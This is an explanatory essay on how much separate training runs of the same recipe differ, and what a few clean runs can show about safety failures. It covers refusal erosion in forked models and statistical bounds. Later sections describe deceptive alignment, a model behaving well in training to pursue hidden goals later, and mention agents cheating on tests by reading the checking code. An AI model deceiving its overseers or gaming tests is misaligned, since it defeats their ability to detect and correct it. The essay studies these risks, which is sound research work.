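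To isolate the effect of a single disturbance, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained two copies of a network on the same data in the same order, but altered one copy's weights slightly at a chosen moment. Changing one weight at the start of training was enough to produce a barrier between the finished copies. The same changes had much less effect when made 0.5% of the way through training. After the halfway point, only disturbances about a tenth the size of the initial weights produced a barrier.

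These experiments suggest that early accidents matter most, which fits Chang and colleagues' finding that runs with the same seed drifted apart. But networks that are connected in weight space may still behave differently. Kwok and colleagues found that copies with no barrier between them still differed somewhat in their internal activity, probably because connected networks can disagree on individual examples, and a safety failure may be one of those examples.

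Language models also fit the pattern less well. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT from three stages of pretraining, and on two of five tasks the most heavily pretrained version was the least stable. They saw a similar effect when they fine-tuned OLMo, a larger model, on mathematics problems. A developer therefore can't assume that more training always makes later results depend less on chance.

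### Branches that differed only in their last data

A fork can also test the effect of a deliberate change. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made six branches of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model that had trained on about 49 billion tokens. Each branch trained on another 500 million tokens from a different source, adding about 1% to the total. One source was ordinary web text, and another was safety text that described harmful requests and criticised unsafe replies to them. All six branches then had identical post-training.

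After the first stage of post-training, in which the models learned from example responses, the web and safety branches differed by only about one point in refusals, general ability and instruction following. The next stage trained them to prefer better-rated answers, with no particular attention to safety. Lu and colleagues measured how much refusal this stage removed:

erosion = refusal rate before the stage − refusal rate after it

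The web branch's refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points and the safety branch's by 24.0. When Lu and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to teach the two branches to find greatest common divisors, both learned the task equally well, but the refusal rate fell by 16.9 points in the web branch and only 6.1 in the safety branch.

The order of the data also mattered. In another test, two branches were trained on the same safety text and the same filtered web text, but in opposite orders. The branch that ended with the safety text lost 2.6 points on one set of harmful requests, while the branch that began with it lost 12.7.

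The effect shrank when the same 500 million tokens came later in a longer run.

| Tokens before the fork | Last window as a share of these | Extra refusal the safety branch kept |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
| 504 billion | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
| 4 trillion | 0.0125% | about 0.5 points |

The middle result is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points across seeds. These results don't show whether a proportionally larger window, about 40 billion tokens, would affect the longest run as strongly as the shortest.

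Because the branches differed in their data by design, the experiment shows causal dependence on the past but provides little evidence about chance. The three seeds in the main experiment covered only the later stages, so an accident within one branch's last window could explain part of its result. It is unlikely to explain all of it, since a second family of models showed a gap in the same direction. The safety branch was not simply safer, because it also refused more harmless requests, and a separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two branches' answers were.

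### What a few clean runs can rule out

Suppose that a share p of all possible runs of a recipe would produce some failure, and that the developer's tests always detect it. The chance that n independent runs all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the share of runs that would fail |
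|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

One clean run is therefore compatible with a recipe that fails almost every time, and one failed run rules out only failure rates below 5%. A developer may have other good reasons to think a failure is rare, but a single clean run adds little to them.

A small number of runs will almost always miss a rare outcome. If a failure has a 0.3% chance of occurring in each run, the rate at which Ferguson and Lalejini's populations solved their problem, twelve runs will miss it about 96% of the time. It would take about 1,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once. A developer who plans to run the recipe once might accept that risk. But if different groups ran similar recipes 300 times in all, there would be about a 59% chance that at least one of them got the failure.

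The table also assumes that the tests never miss the failure. If they detect it in only a share d of the runs that have it, the upper bound must be divided by d. If d is 0.5, twelve clean runs give an upper bound of 44%, and three give no bound.

### A thousand agents from one run

Open-ended searches often produce whole populations of agents, but agents from one run are not independent trials, as with XLand. If ρ is the correlation between two agents from the same run, then N agents from that run tell a developer about as much about the recipe's average as this many agents from separate runs:

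N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between agents in a run is 0.1, a thousand agents provide about as much information as ten independent ones. If it is 0.5, they provide about as much as two, and adding more agents can never raise that number above two. The correlation can't be estimated from a single run.

Test episodes are even less direct evidence of whether a finding would recur in another run. *Let's Play Again* (2019), a paper on agents that play Atari games, distinguishes the variability of one trained agent from the variability caused by training with different seeds. If an agent gets through 10,000 independent test episodes without a failure, its own failure rate in such episodes is very probably below 0.03%. But those episodes all test the product of one training run, so the upper bound on the share of reruns that would produce a failing agent is still 95%.

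The same reasoning explains why Chang and colleagues gained more precision from three base models than from four post-trained copies of a single model. Extra agents and episodes are still worth testing because they may reveal a failure that a smaller test would miss.

### How reinforcement learning researchers learned to count seeds

From 2017 onwards, researchers in reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards, argued publicly about this. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated running robot ten times, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a statistical test gave p = 0.0016.

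There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and in some of them the group averages will look far apart by chance. The example therefore shows that averages of five runs can mislead, but not how often they do. Five was a generous number at the time. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), none of the deep reinforcement learning papers that Henderson's team reviewed had used more than five seeds, and neither had the team's own paper. Henderson's team also says that some researchers reported only the best few of their runs.

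They also calculated how uncertain such averages are. On the running robot, one algorithm averaged 3,888 points and another 3,043, but the 95% intervals were 2,288 to 5,131 and 1,920 to 4,165. The intervals overlap so much that the data don't establish which algorithm was better, although the averages alone would suggest it was the first.

Agarwal and colleagues measured the problem in 2021 on a set of Atari games. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), their main result was that with five runs per game, a useless change looked like an improvement more than half the time. Several well-known improvements disappeared or reversed once they accounted for uncertainty. They recommended reporting intervals and using the interquartile mean, which discards the best and worst quarters of the runs before averaging.

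The interquartile mean summarizes typical performance well but is a poor measure of safety. Suppose eleven of twelve runs produce agents that never attack, and the twelfth produces one that attacks in 60% of tests. The ordinary mean attack rate is 5%, but the interquartile mean is zero because it discards the twelfth run. A safety report should therefore list the result of every run.

### The dispute over path dependence

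Some alignment researchers treat how much runs agree as a general property of machine learning. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Evan Hubinger, 2022) describes two extremes. If path dependence is high, runs of the same recipe can end in very different models, depending on what each one learned first. If it is low, similar training processes converge on essentially the same solution.

Hubinger found evidence for both high and low path dependence. The BERT copies that handled swapped subjects and objects so differently suggest high path dependence, as do the varying results of reinforcement learning. But some small networks trained on arithmetic seem to learn nothing useful for a long time and then settle on an exactly correct method, which suggests low path dependence. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence but acknowledged that the truth could lie in between.

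If path dependence is low, one run is a good guide to its reruns. If it is high, a clean run is weak evidence that the next will be clean, but a test halfway through may be a good guide to how the same run will end, because early behavior persists. Even when runs resemble one another, an early test may miss what happens later. In hide-and-seek, the runs had similar results, but an early test would have missed the last exploit.

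Hubinger's main concern is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only to protect different goals that it means to pursue later. He argues that training favours this outcome in either case.

His argument for high path dependence concerns the order in which a model learns things. The model first learns rough substitutes for the goal its developers intend, such as moving right in a game where the coin is always on the right. It then learns about the world, including its own training, faster than these substitutes improve. Training can correct the model's goals little by little, which takes many steps, or it can make the rough goals long-term, which takes fewer. A model with long-term goals has a reason to do whatever training rewards, so its score improves at once.

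In the case of low path dependence, Hubinger argues from simplicity. An aligned model has to encode what its developers want, or a reliable way of finding it out. A deceptive model can have almost any long-term goal, including a very simple one, so many more goals are compatible with deception than with alignment. Deception also requires some extra reasoning each time the model acts, but Hubinger doubts that the pressure against this is enough to prevent it.

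*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) rejects the argument that deceptive models, or schemers, are likely because more kinds of them are possible. The same reasoning would predict that networks fail on new data. Researchers have deliberately built networks that fit their training examples almost perfectly and do no better than chance on others, but ordinary training seldom produces them. One reply is to count settings of the weights instead of kinds of behaviour, since some behaviours correspond to far more settings than others. This reply would require evidence that deceptive models account for more of these settings, which the argument from simplicity alone does not provide.

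This is a strong objection to counting alone, but it doesn't affect the argument about the order of learning. That argument concerns when a model acquires its goals and its knowledge of training, so forks could in principle test it. For now it is plausible but has little direct evidence behind it.

There may also be no single answer for all of machine learning. In reinforcement learning and open-ended search, early accidents can grow by changing what the run encounters later, which they can't do in pretraining because the text is fixed. Even under one recipe, some traits can recur across runs while others don't. In Chang and colleagues' reruns, much of what made a jailbreak effective recurred, but the best attack usually differed.

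Deceptive alignment would be the hardest failure to study by counting runs. A deceptive model passes behavioural tests, so the detection rate d is close to zero and dividing by it makes the bound useless. Twelve clean runs would look the same whether none or all of the models were deceptive. Hubinger suggests inspecting models' internal workings early in training, before they are capable of hiding anything.

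### With the budget for one full run

Most developers don't have enough compute for 59 full runs. Chang and colleagues cite a team that pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models, using about 15,000 GPU-hours for each. At that rate, 59 runs would take about 885,000 GPU-hours, and the leading models are much larger. A developer who can do only one full run still has some options that require less compute.

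The most direct test is to run the recipe many times at a small size. If half of twelve small runs develop an unwanted behaviour, the recipe leaves that behaviour to chance, and a full-sized run that doesn't show it deserves less trust. But results from small runs may not hold at full size. The share of runs that learn something can change with a network's size, as it did in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, and small models can't show a failure that depends on abilities they lack.

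Late forks avoid the problem of size. If a fork starts after a fraction f of the run, m forks cost

m × (1 − f) full runs

Ten forks from the 90% mark take as much compute as one more full run, and ten from the 99% mark take a tenth of that. Each fork should go through all of post-training, since Lu and colleagues' branches looked alike before the last stage. But if 59 forks from one saved state are all clean, the 5% bound applies only to futures from that state. An accident in the first few percent of training would be present in every fork, so comparing the forks would not reveal it.

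Early saved states are worth keeping in case a failure discovered later requires a replay experiment, since retraining with the same seed would probably not recreate them.

The third option is to look for a cause that reruns would share. Suppose agents cheat on a test, and the developer suspects they do so because they can see the code that checks their answers. The developer can hide that code in half of the forks and leave it visible in the rest. If cheating continues only in the forks where the code is visible, seeing it is probably part of the cause, and a rerun that leaves it visible is more likely to produce cheating. Ferguson and Lalejini would call this an engineered replay. Ecoffet and colleagues proposed something similar on a larger scale, varying a search's settings widely to find the ones that reliably steer its results.

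Other developers' models can serve as extra runs for this purpose, as other teams' Go programs did for the attack on KataGo. A failure that never appears in those models is harder to interpret, because they differ in their recipes as well as by chance.

Such tests cover only the causes somebody has thought of. A cause's effect may also depend on something peculiar to the run in which the developer tested it, just as the effect of the citrate gene in Leon and colleagues' study depended on which bacteria received it.
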